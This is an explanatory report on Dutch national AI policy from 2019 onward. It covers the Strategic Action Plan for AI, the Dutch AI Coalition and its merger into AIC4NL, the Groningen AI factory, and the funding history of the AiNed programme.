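# The Netherlands' 2019 Strategic Action Plan for AI and the Dutch AI Coalition

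## Who wrote the 2019 plan, and what did it commit the government to?

The Dutch government's *Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence* (SAPAI) was the country's first national AI strategy. Mona Keijzer, then state secretary for economic affairs and climate policy, sent it to parliament on 8 October 2019. On the same day, companies, public bodies and research institutions launched the Dutch AI Coalition (Nederlandse AI Coalitie, or NL AIC), a public-private partnership that was to carry out much of the plan. The coalition later helped win public money for the AiNed investment programme. SAPAI is a policy document of about sixty pages, not a law, and covers subjects including police work, greenhouse farming, school curricula and competition rules.

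A state secretary in the Netherlands is a junior minister who answers to parliament for part of a ministry's work. Keijzer, a Christian Democrat (CDA), held the post from October 2017 until 25 September 2021, when Prime Minister Mark Rutte dismissed her for publicly questioning the cabinet's coronavirus pass. Several departments shared responsibility for digital policy, so she also sent her covering letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2019), on behalf of six ministers (justice and security, legal protection, social affairs, education, primary and secondary education, and the interior) and the state secretary for the interior. The ministries of defence, health and agriculture also have actions in SAPAI, but their ministers were not among the senders.

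### Where the plan came from

The push for a strategy began outside the government. In 2018 the think tank DenkWerk published a report on AI. That November the employers' confederation VNO-NCW and its partners published *AI voor Nederland* ("AI for the Netherlands"), known as the AINED report, which urged the government to adopt a national strategy. In December the European Commission called on every member state to draw up its own plan.

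At a digitalisation conference in Hilversum, Keijzer first promised the Dutch AI plan for before the summer of 2019, according to Computable, a Dutch IT news outlet. The cabinet then postponed the plan until after the summer in its yearly update of the national digitalisation strategy, which also made AI a top priority for the next twelve months, Computable reported. In June 2019 the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), an independent body that advises the government, counted at least 25 countries that already had an AI strategy.

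The last step before publication came from the Taskforce AI, a group of eight people whom the ministry worked with on the plan. In an appendix to the Taskforce AI's *Algoritmen die werken voor iedereen* (2019) ("Algorithms that work for everyone"), a position paper of 18 July, they appear by name:

- Cees Oudshoorn, director of VNO-NCW, as chair
- Focco Vijselaar, a director-general at the Ministry of Economic Affairs
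- Peter Zijlema of IBM Benelux
- Hans de Jong of Philips Nederland
- Rina Joosten of Seedlink, a recruitment technology company
- Jan-Ernst de Groot of the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize
- Peter Werkhoven of TNO, the national organisation for applied research
- Inald Lagendijk of Dutch Digital Delta, the official "top team" for the digital sector

Nobody on the list represented a trade union, a consumer organisation or a civil-society group. The companies and research institutions took responsibility for the position paper, and the ministry helped prepare it.

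### How far business shaped the text

SAPAI followed the Taskforce quite closely, at least in its diagnosis. The government wrote in the plan that it had created it together with the Taskforce, and called the AINED report and the Taskforce's paper "important building blocks". The Nederlandse AI Coalitie (2019), in its first action agenda, likewise said the Taskforce had given input to the plan and worked on it with ministries. The influence is clearest in the passage on why the country had to speed up. There the government cites only the AINED report and makes the same argument the Taskforce made in July, that AI markets tend towards "winner takes all", early movers keep their lead, and a country that waits will end up dependent on others.

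Officials called AI a "key technology", a category the ministry already used in its innovation policy. They kept the term even though the Taskforce had rejected it, insisting that AI was a basic innovation on a par with the steam engine or electricity. The consultancy De Argumentenfabriek held sessions with civil servants to sharpen and structure the plan's goals, according to its one-page map of those goals, *Doelenkaart Strategisch Actieplan voor Artificiële Intelligentie (SAPAI)* (2019).

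The Taskforce got much less of what it wanted on targets and money. It wanted a European AI centre in the Netherlands by 2021, about 400 extra researchers by the end of 2023 and a national growth fund for AI start-ups in 2020. SAPAI left the centre as a proposal for the NL AIC to work out, did not include the 400 researchers, and referred start-ups to existing schemes for venture capital and innovation loans. Business therefore supplied much of the argument for action and took on a good part of the work through the coalition, but did not get the government to commit the sums it wanted.

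### Three tracks, eleven objectives

The plan's main objective is for the Netherlands to take advantage of AI's opportunities while safeguarding the public interests at stake. The government divided it into three tracks with eleven objectives in total, and Appendix 1 lists the actions under each. A count of the appendix gives 105 actions, consistent with the "more than a hundred concrete actions" reported in the HSD Foundation's *Launch Dutch Strategic Action Plan for AI and AI Coalition* (2019).

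| Track | Objectives | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities | AI for societal problems; AI in the government's own work; AI entrepreneurship | 36 |
| 2. Conditions | Research and innovation; training and talent; usable data; digital connectivity | 42 |
| 3. Foundations | Public values and human rights; trust; open markets and consumer protection; security | 27 |

The first track relies on public-private partnership. The government saw its role as creating the right conditions and using AI in its own domain, and wrote that companies would "ultimately" make the difference. Under this track, the foreign ministry promised to appoint six start-up liaison officers by 2020, in San Francisco/Los Angeles, New York/Boston, Singapore, Berlin, Paris and London. The justice and interior ministries ran a competition for small firms to propose AI tools for public tasks. They had accepted 21 proposals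 for feasibility studies and would choose some for a second phase in 2020. The defence ministry promised to publish its own vision on AI in 2020.

The second track contains the more expensive items. The education ministry put €18 million into a national supercomputer at SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes. The social affairs ministry planned STAP, a scheme of personal training budgets worth more than €200 million, though it was open to anyone up to pension age and had no special link to AI. The government also wanted digital literacy in the school curriculum and planned a legal basis for this in 2021.

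The plan did little about some problems in this track. Every university with a bachelor's programme in AI had capped enrolment for 2019–2020 because there were too few lecturers and too little money to pay them. The government called this undesirable and asked the universities to address it in their plans for each academic field and to seek help from other universities and employers. It added €70 million for those plans, but they covered science and technology, the social sciences and the humanities together. The government also said the Dutch share of the world's AI publications had dropped from 4% to under 2%, mainly because other countries had stepped up their efforts.

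The third track, on rights, trust, markets and security, is about as long as each of the other two. Its part on public values and human rights is short because the cabinet discussed that subject in more detail in a separate letter to parliament the same day. Another letter that day covered safeguards for the government's own use of algorithms and data analysis.

### What kind of actions they were

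Many of the 105 entries are "actions" only in a loose sense. Taking every seventh entry in the appendix gives a sample of fifteen.

| Kind | Actions in the sample |
|---|---|
| New commitments (2) | Chamber of Commerce information on AI for small firms, from 2020; a "transparency lab" where government bodies exchange knowledge about algorithms |
| Work already under way (4) | The competition for small firms; start-up missions by the agency TechLeap.nl; the digitalisation agenda for schools; research calls on responsible AI with an existing data programme |
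| Studies, letters, talks and meetings (9) | A letter to parliament on AI in healthcare; expert meetings for technical staff; workshops by research institutes; a mission to Singapore and talks with other countries; research on AI and work; a study of how courses can adapt to new technology; talks on AI in telecom networks; a call for EU guidelines on competition rules; research on cyber defence |

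A few of these entries could go in a different row, since funding a research call is arguably more than continuing existing work, but moving them would not change the overall result much. Roughly three in five entries involve gathering information or holding discussions, and the two new commitments are modest. The small sample of fifteen misses the supercomputer and the liaison officers, which were concrete and easy to check, so it may slightly understate the share of new commitments.

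The plan also lists as actions some steps the government had already taken, including a letter on privacy that the minister for legal protection had sent four months earlier, in June 2019, and the Dutch vote that spring for an EU consumer directive. It lists a plan to set up field labs with IT lecturers twice, once under research and once under training. It has few numerical targets, and one of them, 200 small and medium-sized firms working with innovative applications by 2020, covers information technology in general and not just AI.

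The government described the plan as a first step, and in 2019 it may have been sensible to study decision-making algorithms before regulating them. But the plan's "more than a hundred concrete actions" were not all new.

### The money in Appendix 2

In the plan's second appendix the government estimated that it spent about €45 million a year on AI research and innovation. The breakdown is clearest in the original text by the Dutch government, since the English translation credits the first item to "ESA", where the Dutch has EZK, the initials of the economic affairs ministry:

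- €15 million through that ministry's grants for companies that take part in EU technology programmes
- €11 million from the same ministry for TNO, a subsidy for public-private research, and the regional development agencies
- €10 million from the defence ministry for AI-related security research at TNO
- €5 million from other ministries, including justice, the interior and agriculture
- €4 million through the education ministry and the research council NWO for public-private research

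This was an estimate of existing spending, not a new budget. Most Dutch innovation money goes through general schemes that reserve nothing for AI, so officials can only work out afterwards how much was spent on it. The results are rough. For example, in the WBSO, a tax scheme for research and development, the share of projects whose description mentioned AI, machine learning or a related term rose from 1.8% in 2014 to 5.8% in 2018, but nobody had checked whether the companies were developing AI.

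There was little new money besides the supercomputer and €10 million a year that AI shared with other key technologies. The government also mentioned that two ministers were looking into an investment fund, which became the National Growth Fund. It expected more money from the EU. Dutch parties had received €61 million from the EU's research programme for AI-related projects between 2014 and 2017, or about €15 million a year. The government reckoned that if they kept their share of about 6%, they could receive some €48 million a year, more than its own estimated spending.

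France had pledged €1.5 billion over the five years to 2022, and Germany €3 billion over the seven years to 2025. That averages about €300 million a year for France and €430 million for Germany, compared with €45 million for the Netherlands. Population explains much of the gap, but France and Germany still pledged more per inhabitant, at roughly €4.50 and €5 a year, compared with €2.60 for the Netherlands.

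Even that comparison makes the Dutch position look better than it was, because its two sides measure different things. The Taskforce AI treated the French and German pledges as extra public money and remarked that the Netherlands had nothing comparable yet. It cited calculations by the consultancy Birch that matching other countries' plans proportionally would take between €24 million and €150 million of additional public money a year, depending on ambition. Seven years at the top of that range, matched by business, gives about €2 billion, the sum the NL AIC adopted as its goal. Computable reported on the day of the launch that the cabinet and companies would invest this sum together, but Appendix 2 contains no such commitment.

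### Three figures that do not quite fit

On 8 October 2019 the economic affairs ministry put that year's public spending on AI at €64 million and aimed to double it, according to the same Computable article. In June 2020 the cabinet announced €23.5 million for the NL AIC.

The second amount covered 2020 to 2024, so about €4.7 million a year, and came on top of the €45 million, as Computable reported from the updated digitalisation strategy. The cabinet also pointed to €35 million that had gone to AI-relevant research infrastructure in April 2020.

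The €64 million is harder to explain. Appendix 2 mentions a separate €19 million grant for fundamental research at six universities on how AI can strengthen human intelligence. Adding this to the €45 million gives exactly €64 million, which may well be the explanation, but the government did not set out the sum in SAPAI, and the €19 million was a single award, not yearly spending. NL Times' *Artificial intelligence the focus of Cabinet's new digital strategy* describes the €64 million as money invested in the coalition during 2019. This can hardly be right, because the coalition only started in October of that year and the ministry's own explanation had been about public spending on AI as a whole.

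Whatever the €64 million included, the new grant to the coalition added only €4.7 million a year, about 7% of the increase needed to double that sum.

### Reporting to parliament

In November 2019, within weeks of the plan's publication, members of parliament Verhoeven and Amhaouch (2019) observed in *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Amhaouch* that the money came partly from general schemes and partly from funds that did not exist yet. They said parliament could therefore hardly track or control it, and asked the cabinet to publish its AI investments every year in a form that others could check afterwards.

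The government had already called SAPAI an agenda to be updated annually. It said it would inform parliament about the actions through the progress report on the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy, the broader policy the cabinet had launched in 2018. Otherwise, each ministry would monitor its own actions in its own way.

The Dutch government reported on its progress for two years. Committees of the lower house discussed SAPAI with Keijzer on 12 March 2020, and on 25 June she and three colleagues sent parliament an update and a progress report under a covering letter, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2020). *Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie 2020* (2020) has a chapter on AI, an annex on the status of the actions and an overview of funding. The annex is organised under the digitalisation strategy's headings rather than SAPAI's eleven objectives. *Nederlandse Digitaliseringsstrategie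 2021* (2021), published that April, has four pages on AI, down from nine the year before.

The Dutch government later listed its digital policy papers in sequence. After the 2021 strategy came a March 2022 letter on the main lines of digital policy and a November 2022 work agenda, both about digitalisation in general rather than the 2019 plan.

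## Who has led the Dutch AI Coalition, and did it meet its own targets?

The government had left much of SAPAI's practical work to the Dutch AI Coalition (NL AIC), which grew quickly even as the cabinet's own reporting on the plan got shorter. The coalition started on 8 October 2019 with about 65 organisations, including Rabobank, IBM, Philips, the police and research institutions, according to its launch press release, *65 organisaties slaan handen ineen om Nederland op de kaart zetten* (2019).

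A day earlier, Hueck and van Wijnen (2019) reported in *Bedrijfsleven wil miljard in AI steken*, an article in the business daily Het Financieele Dagblad, that the coalition intended to invest more than €1 billion over seven years, or about €150 million a year. Actual spending would depend on the projects proposed. The coalition expected the state to match the sum but would go ahead without a subsidy. Insiders doubted that the cabinet would promise specific amounts, and it did not do so in SAPAI.

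It is unclear whether anyone counted how much businesses invested. The coalition left the €1 billion out of the success criteria it published at its launch. Companies were also already investing in AI, so a count would have needed a baseline to separate new spending from existing spending. The only hint from inside the coalition came in an early 2021 interview, when its manager told Computable that investment was where the Netherlands lagged behind.

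### The people in charge

Two members of the Taskforce AI, Cees Oudshoorn of VNO-NCW and Focco Vijselaar of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, presented the coalition to the public and signed the foreword to its first action agenda. The coalition's founders therefore included a senior civil servant, Vijselaar.

Kees van der Klauw ran the coalition from day to day. He became its strategist and manager in October 2019, according to Atos' *Nederlandse AI Coalitie wint aan invloed door samenwerking*, the magazine version of the interview in Computable. He had written his doctorate at Delft on semiconductor devices and spent his career at Philips. In 2015 he helped set up a European industry alliance for the Internet of Things.

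As manager, he argued for public investment in AI. He wanted the data protection authority and the financial markets regulator to join discussions about new applications early instead of only checking them afterwards. He told Computable that the law was often clear, but that countries and even government departments interpreted it differently. He therefore wanted to work out the rules one sector at a time, and to include people from outside business and government.

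A Strategy Team replaced the Taskforce. An early NL AIC membership list has nineteen names, including six of the Taskforce's eight members. The new members made the group less dominated by business. They included people from the interior ministry, the association of municipalities, the universities and Statistics Netherlands, as well as Marleen Stikker of Waag Society, which works on technology and society. The team still had no one from a trade union or consumer organisation.

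The team later shrank to fourteen members, according to NL AIC's *Strategy Team*. Oudshoorn and Peter Werkhoven of TNO were the only Taskforce members left, and Jos de Groot, director for the digital economy, held the economic affairs ministry's seat. Neither of the coalition's lists identifies a chair, though Oudshoorn, who had chaired the team's predecessor, was the obvious candidate.

It is also unclear who succeeded Van der Klauw as manager, or who leads the merged organisation, AIC4NL, in 2026. *AI Coalition for the Netherlands*, its profile on the European project matchmaking site b2match, lists no chair or director. The only contact listed is Ted van Hoof, who leads the organisation's EU AI projects.

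### How the coalition worked

The Strategy Team set the strategy and annual plans, and prepared bids for public investment. It was also responsible for evaluating the coalition's progress against its objectives. Below it, the Programme Team brought together the working group chairs and was responsible for carrying out the strategy. The Coalition Desk, a small professional staff under the coalition manager, organised events, kept membership records and helped participants apply for EU funds.

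Participants worked on five themes that applied to every sector: skills, research and innovation, data sharing, social acceptance, and start-ups. They also worked on "application areas", meaning sectors such as energy or defence. The themes were meant to solve shared problems once instead of separately in each sector. For example, a hospital and a factory may both want to train an algorithm on data that other organisations do not want to hand over. The data-sharing group could develop a method for both sectors, such as federated learning, which trains the algorithm where the data are held.

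When it launched, the coalition had written plans for three application areas: security and justice, energy, and industry. It later had working groups in twelve areas, including culture, ports and financial services, according to NL AIC's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The coalition did not direct the groups' content. Participants brought in their own projects, did the work themselves and settled intellectual property in separate contracts.

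Companies with a turnover above €25 million paid €15,000 a year, and other organisations paid €1,000. Participants also had to contribute working days each month. Start-ups, educational institutions and NGOs could negotiate an exemption from the fee and contribute more work instead. Groups of ten or more small firms from one sector received a 50% discount. Newcomers could try the coalition for up to six months for €500.

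The Coalition Desk cost about €1.2 million a year. The Nederlandse AI Coalitie expected the economic affairs ministry to pay around half, which left €600,000 for participants, equal to the full fees of forty large companies. In its later FAQ, the coalition named the interior ministry as its government funder instead. This money paid for a network and its meetings, and was far less than the €150 million a year that businesses had talked about. The coalition could fund projects on a larger scale only after the cabinet gave it €23.5 million in 2020.

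Membership had passed 400 by early 2021, and NL AIC's *Netherlands AI Coalition is committed to the development and application* lists 486 participants in 2024. Most of the growth therefore came in the first year and a half. ECP's undated biography *Kees van der Klauw* lists over 500, so either membership had peaked before 2024 or the figure was rounded up. Seven regional AI hubs also grew out of the coalition and, according to the NL AIC, connect local companies and research institutions.

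### Eight targets for three years

In its October 2019 action agenda, the coalition listed eight things that would make it a success within three years, by about October 2022. It planned to evaluate its results every year, starting with a Strategy Team review at the end of 2020.

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Ten AI applications built and tested | Projects started; ten tested applications not confirmed |
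| A European knowledge and innovation centre in the Netherlands | Unclear for 2022; a different kind of EU centre opened in 2026 |
| 400 extra researchers at Dutch institutions | Unclear |
| Practical, widely supported ethical frameworks | Work started; level of support unclear |
| Data sharing in practice in every application area | Some projects; every area doubtful |
| A top European position in social acceptance and human-centred AI | No ranking chosen |
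| A flourishing AI ecosystem, with start-ups in Europe's top three | No ranking chosen; manager saw a lag in 2021 |
| Recognition at home and abroad as the engine of Dutch AI policy | Largely met at home |

**Applications.** By April 2021 the coalition had put part of its government grant into five projects at TNO, according to TNO's *Dutch AI Coalition invests in Appl.AI program* (2021). TNO was already running fifteen others with government and industry. The grant was initial funding for research over the next five years, so the projects it funded could run well past the 2022 deadline.

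In his 2021 interview, Van der Klauw mentioned other projects, including one with provinces and cities to improve public services and one on predicting hidden poverty. He described these as work the coalition had begun, not as finished applications. The NL AIC's website later described the goal as "impactful AI innovations in at least 10 economic and social sectors", which is broader than ten tested applications but harder to check.

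The coalition had two ideas in 2019 for its promised European centre. Its research group wanted to bring one of the planned European centres of excellence to the Netherlands. Its security group proposed a European institute for AI, peace, justice and security, and considered the Vector Institute in Toronto a promising model. The Groningen AI factory, in which AIC4NL is a partner, has EU funding, but its main job is to give companies, researchers and public bodies computing power and support. Its expertise centre opened only in 2026, so even if the factory counts as the promised centre, it came more than three years late.

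The coalition set a specific target of 400 extra researchers but gave no starting figure to measure the increase from. The target was also hard to reach. Max Welling, a professor of machine learning in Amsterdam, told Hueck and van Wijnen that he had just lost a young researcher to a German university that offered a much better salary and more room for the researcher's own work. The coalition also wanted universities to lift their caps on AI student numbers by the next academic year, and more teaching would have competed with research for the same people.

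**Ethical frameworks.** The coalition's main instrument was the ELSA lab, a project in which researchers, companies, public bodies and citizens study the ethical, legal and social aspects of an AI application. In early 2021, about halfway through the three years, Van der Klauw said that the coalition would set up these labs and that everyone was still working out what the rules should be. AIC4NL now has such labs, so the work continued, but this doesn't show that practical guidelines with wide support existed by 2022.

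Van der Klauw said in 2021 that the coalition had "a few really practical projects" on data sharing, including some that used federated methods. At the end of 2022 the data-sharing group merged with the Dutch hub of Gaia-X, a European data infrastructure project, and a separate Data Sharing Coalition to form a new centre. The NL AIC announced that Peter Verkoulen, who led the centre, also became chair of the coalition's data-sharing working group. Combining three overlapping groups was a sensible organisational change, but showing that data sharing worked in all twelve application areas would have taken much more than a few projects.

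The coalition wanted the Netherlands near the top in Europe for social acceptance of AI, and in the top three for successful start-ups. It did not say which ranking it would use for either. A country's start-up ranking can vary widely depending on whether it is based on the number of firms, the money they raise or their value, and whether it is adjusted for population. Van der Klauw thought Dutch science and digital infrastructure were good, but said the number of start-ups could be higher.

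The coalition's strongest case for having met its targets is on recognition. It developed AiNed, the programme that won money from the National Growth Fund, and the government later gave the coalition's successor, AIC4NL, a place in the Groningen consortium. *Fiche 1*, a late 2025 Dutch government paper on the EU's strategy for applying AI, also described AIC4NL as presenting the Netherlands abroad as a single AI ecosystem. The government's praise counts for less because a ministry helped found the coalition and paid for part of it. The praise is also little evidence of what other countries thought.

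The coalition probably met the target about its own standing and made progress on applications and data sharing. Its targets for researchers and start-ups would have been the clearest measure of whether the Netherlands was catching up, but it had not set a starting figure or a ranking for them in 2019, so even a good result would have been hard to prove.

### The merger into AIC4NL

On 1 January 2025 the coalition merged with AiNed, the investment programme it had designed, to form AI Coalitie 4 NL (AIC4NL). The two now have a single mission, strategy and organisation, according to *The AI Coalition for the Netherlands*, a description by coalition partner Tomatoworld.

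AIC4NL kept the regional hubs and the sector working groups. From AiNed it gained funding tools, such as fellowship grants to attract leading researchers and innovation labs to bring applications to market faster. Computable also reported a €6 million fund, Breaking Barriers, for AI start-ups and growing companies. The old coalition had depended mainly on participants bringing their own projects and money, so the new funding substantially changed what the coalition could offer them.

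The new organisation's Agenda 2025–2027 has three pillars: increasing its reach, tackling societal issues and stimulating technological transformation with AI. In b2match's summary, these are much more general than the 2019 targets.

### The Groningen AI factory

AIC4NL's largest joint project is the AI factory in Groningen. "AI factory" is the EU's term for a publicly funded AI supercomputer with an expertise centre that helps people use it. The consortium setting it up includes AIC4NL, a new foundation for the factory, the IT cooperative SURF, TNO and the regional partnership Samenwerking Noord. SURF will host the computer. In a December 2025 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025) said AIC4NL brings to the project a central role in coordinating Dutch AI and a wide network of public and private organisations.

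The factory has a budget of €202.6 million:

- €71.7 million from the EU, through its joint undertaking for supercomputers, EuroHPC
- €70.9 million from six Dutch ministries
- €60 million from Groningen and northern Drenthe, through the earthquake recovery programme Nij Begun

Among the ministries, economic affairs pays €31 million and defence €30 million. The education, interior, agriculture and health ministries together add just under €10 million. The defence share is striking because the ministry presented the facility mainly as help for innovative small firms, researchers and public bodies, although it listed security among the fields that should benefit.

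The expertise centre is already operating in the former Niemeyer factory in Groningen. Until the Dutch computer is ready, its staff help users apply for time on machines elsewhere in Europe. The first northern organisation to get time this way was a knowledge centre on unwanted water plants, according to GIC's *Eerste Noordelijke organisatie profiteert al van Groningse AI-fabriek*.

The supercomputer will be smaller than planned. Officials budgeted about €64 million for the machine itself in early 2025, but the prices of processors, memory and storage have risen sharply since then. Axel Berg, who leads the procurement at SURF, told a regional broadcaster that the money would no longer buy a machine of the intended size, as OOG Groningen's *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek wordt kleiner dan verwacht* (2026) reported in August.

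In September SURF chose a site at Eurofiber's data centre on the Zernike Campus, which already has a grid connection and supplies nearly all its waste heat to a local heating company. Construction should take place in 2027 and the computer be fully operational in early 2028, according to OOG Groningen's *Supercomputer voor AI-fabriek komt op Zernike Campus* (2026). This is at the later end of the ministry's earlier estimate of late 2027 or early 2028.

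Martijn Gribnau, a former chief executive of the bank de Volksbank, will become the factory's general director on 11 January 2027. GIC's *Martijn Gribnau wordt algemeen directeur AI-fabriek* reports that he wants to agree on a direction with "a few clear goals" with the consortium and users within 100 days. The consortium must carry out a midterm review in 2029, which the funders will commission and pay for.

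## How much public money did AiNed get, and what was it spent on?

The AiNed programme received €189 million from the National Growth Fund. The usually quoted figure of €204.5 million includes €44 million that the government had promised conditionally, of which AiNed later received only €28.5 million. Both totals are far below the €1.05 billion the applicants wanted over seven years, which was roughly the state contribution the coalition had hoped for in 2019.

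### How the fund makes decisions

The cabinet set up the National Growth Fund in 2020 for public investments meant to raise long-term economic growth. The fund had €20 billion to spend over five years on education and skills, research and innovation, and infrastructure. In 2024 politicians redirected the money for the last two rounds, so the fund no longer takes new proposals, according to the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Jaarverslag 2024*. The fund now has about €11 billion for 50 projects.

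An independent committee judges the proposals. Its first chair was Jeroen Dijsselbloem, a former finance minister. The two ministers in charge of the fund only check that a recommended project does not conflict with cabinet policy, as they explained in the Ministeries van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en Financiën's *Brief van de Ministers van Economische Zaken en Klimaat en Financiën* (2021). A project that the committee turns down gets nothing in that round. The committee can recommend:

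- an award, if the plan needs little or no change
- a conditional award, which the applicants receive once the committee has checked that they meet its conditions
- a reservation, which sets money aside until the committee has assessed a better plan or seen results from an earlier phase

A reservation can therefore come to nothing, and much of AiNed's did.

Only ministries could apply in the first round. Keijzer submitted AiNed in September 2020, according to *Besluit tot verlening subsidie* (du Chatenier and Netten, 2022), a grant decision by the government's enterprise agency, RVO. The fifteen proposals in that round asked for €24.4 billion in total, but the fund had €4 billion for 2021.

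### Why AiNed got only part of its first request

The economic affairs ministry and the coalition applied for €345 million for a two-year first phase. They expected companies and other parties to add €353 million. The plan had twelve funding instruments, including research posts, training courses, innovation labs and regional hubs. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds recommended up to €276 million in its *Rapport eerste beoordelingsronde* (2021), and the cabinet adopted this advice in full in April 2021.

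The committee agreed with the applicants that the Netherlands was making too little use of AI. It rated the expected economic effect and the strategic case as high, but the plan and its governance only as average. It objected mainly that the programme was too large and complex to manage. The applicants said they would concentrate on four areas (energy, health, mobility and high-tech industry), but these were still broad, and the choice affected only one of the twelve instruments.

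The committee also wanted better evidence that the activities would solve specific problems. For example, the reason hospitals fail to adopt AI may differ from the reason logistics companies do, and the applicants had not explained this. They proposed large sums for training without showing where existing courses fell short. The committee also wanted a better explanation of the costs, which included:

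- 20 innovation labs at €5 million each
- seven large application projects at €15 million each
- 100 projects to bring research to market at €500,000 each
- new teaching material at ten institutions, at €6 million each

These amounts include contributions from other parties.

The applicants forecast that AiNed would add 1.6% to GDP in 2030, which was much too high because they had counted the effect of AI on the whole economy instead of the effect of their own programme. SEO, an economic research institute, estimated 0.12% to 0.15% for all three phases of the programme. Even this would have been a good return, since 0.1% of Dutch GDP was then somewhat under €1 billion a year. But SEO had assumed that AiNed would receive the full €1.05 billion, and it eventually received 18% of that.

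CPB, the government's economic forecasting bureau, also questioned the argument, which the Taskforce AI and the cabinet had relied on in 2019, that countries which fall behind in AI may never catch up. CPB pointed out that many AI applications are valuable because they suit a particular business. The committee doubted that the Netherlands could join the leading AI countries even if the whole programme succeeded, but thought that keeping up would be enough of a success.

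The committee recommended starting with four instruments: the ELSA labs, a talent programme, European research networks and European innovation programmes. It awarded them €44 million and promised another €44 million if they made enough progress in their first year. It reserved €188 million for the other eight instruments and told the applicants to submit a smaller plan for one or two application areas. It left out the remaining €69 million, a fifth of the request, because it thought a narrower programme with larger contributions from others would not need it.

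### From €276 million to €189 million

The committee then cut the amount twice more, in 2022 and 2024.

| Decision (€ million) | Under review | Awarded | Still conditional or reserved | Refused or lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, first request | 345 | 44 | 232 | 69 |
| 2022, reserved money | 188 | 116.5 | 0 | 71.5 |
| 2024, conditional money | 44 | 28.5 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Total | 345 | 189 | 0 | 156 |

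AiNed therefore received about 55% of what it had requested for its first phase.

By April 2022, the applicants had met five of the committee's eight recommendations on the reserved money and partly met the other three. *AiNed* (2022), by the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds, gives the amounts for each part of the programme.

| Part of the programme (€ million) | Requested | Awarded |
|---|---|---|
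| Large application projects | 33.2 | 5.5 |
| Knowledge base | 41.2 | 41.2 |
| People and skills | 55.9 | 49.8 |
| Networks and other items | 57.7 | 20.0 |
| Total | 188.0 | 116.5 |

The applicants kept all four areas instead of narrowing the plan to one or two. They also kept all seven regional hubs, arguing that companies throughout the country needed centres near them in order to use AI. The committee accepted this argument for the hubs. It also welcomed a shorter list of research topics, which included AI for the Dutch language and the protection of privacy. But it still found the programme fragmented, with more than ten instruments, six topics, four areas and seven hubs.

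This affected the large application projects most. Each was meant to bring researchers, companies and regulators together on a problem that none of them could solve alone, such as using AI to balance an electricity grid with more solar panels, wind turbines and electric cars. The committee considered the format unproven and paid for one project instead of six, as a trial. If it worked, the government would have to pay for more projects from other funds.

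More than half of the total cut came from networks and other items. The applicants had asked for a €15 million contingency reserve, which the committee refused, reasoning that a programme of many small grants cannot run over budget the way a delayed building project can. They had also asked for €10.1 million for the coalition's own network, €8.1 million for the hubs and €5.6 million for programme management. The committee thought this was a lot for a few years of organising. The coalition's staff office cost about €1.2 million a year in 2019, so €10.1 million would have paid for it for more than eight years, although the network had grown since then.

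The committee also rejected a one-day course for 35,000 people, which would have cost €6.1 million, or about €175 per person. It doubted that a single day would achieve much and saw little benefit over the existing national online AI course.

In the same advice, the committee said the fund could give AI a temporary boost but was the wrong instrument for the lasting government investment needed to make full use of the technology. AiNed was therefore never meant to substitute for the regular AI budget that the 2019 plan had lacked.

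By 2024 the applicants wanted to spend the conditional €44 million differently. They asked for less for the original instruments and added €15 million for three new "system breakthrough" projects. According to the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Advies voorwaardelijke toekenningen en reserveringen* (2024), the applicants had not explained what these projects were for, how they would select them, how they had arrived at the budget or why this was a better use of the money. The committee refused the €15 million and cut €0.5 million from the amount requested for running the programme. The request resembled one the committee had mostly turned down two years earlier, so it had reason to expect a stronger case.

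It awarded the other €28.5 million:

- €10 million for taking part in European programmes
- €9 million for fellowships
- €8 million for ELSA labs
- €1.5 million for running the programme

The cabinet adopted this advice in full on 12 July 2024 (Ministerie van Economische Zaken, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, 2024). The lapsed €15.5 million went back into the fund's unallocated money. The award would become final once both houses of parliament had approved the 2025 budgets.

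Since then AiNed has had no conditional or reserved money left to claim. It was not one of the two projects whose requests the cabinet granted in early 2026, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house. It was also not among the seven projects in the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Advies reservering, voorwaardelijke toekenningen en significante wijzigingen* (2026), published in June.

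### What the money was for

Adding up the three decisions gives a rough division of the €189 million:

- €91 million (48%) for the knowledge base and for people and skills
- €71 million (38%) for the four instruments that started first, including the fellowships and ELSA labs
- €21.5 million (11%) for networks, running the programme and other items
- €5.5 million (3%) for one large application project

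AiNed therefore became mainly a programme for research, training and cooperation. It lost nearly all of the part that its designers had hoped would force big breakthroughs in the use of AI.

The committee expected the programme to use the money awarded in 2022 to train thousands of people and bring researchers together with innovative small and medium-sized firms. The training was aimed at smaller firms that were early adopters of AI, where the applicants saw the most urgent need. The fellowships first supported junior researchers, and the €9 million from 2024 was meant to keep senior researchers in the Netherlands.

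The results of this funding are harder to establish. Before its 2024 decision, the committee asked the applicants for results, progress on their targets and spending so far, but its published advice does not give the number of fellowships, labs, people trained or firms helped. The committee found the case for continuing the fellowships, ELSA labs and European work convincing, which suggests it was reasonably satisfied with them, though this is weaker evidence than a count of results would be.

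The €189 million is the most AiNed can spend from the fund, not the amount it has spent. The fund transfers money to a ministry, which commits it to universities, companies and other recipients and then pays them in stages. The Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds reported that at the end of 2024, ministries had committed only half of all the money the fund had definitively awarded. Recipients across the fund had spent €1.4 billion of about €5.5 billion in budgeted project costs. AiNed was one of the earliest projects and may have been further along.

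Private money was supposed to add to this. In 2022 the applicants expected other parties to contribute €1.27 for every euro from the fund, and the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds thought the ratio would stay about the same after its cuts. At that ratio, other parties would add about €148 million to the €116.5 million awarded that year.

That target was ambitious by the fund's standards. According to the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds' *Jaarverslag 2025*, recipients of the fund's research and development money had pledged €2.1 billion of their own by the end of 2025, against €3.4 billion from the fund, or about €0.62 per euro. AiNed would have to attract about twice that much per euro to reach its target. The comparison is approximate because some of the fund's projects are largely basic research, which companies have less reason to pay for.

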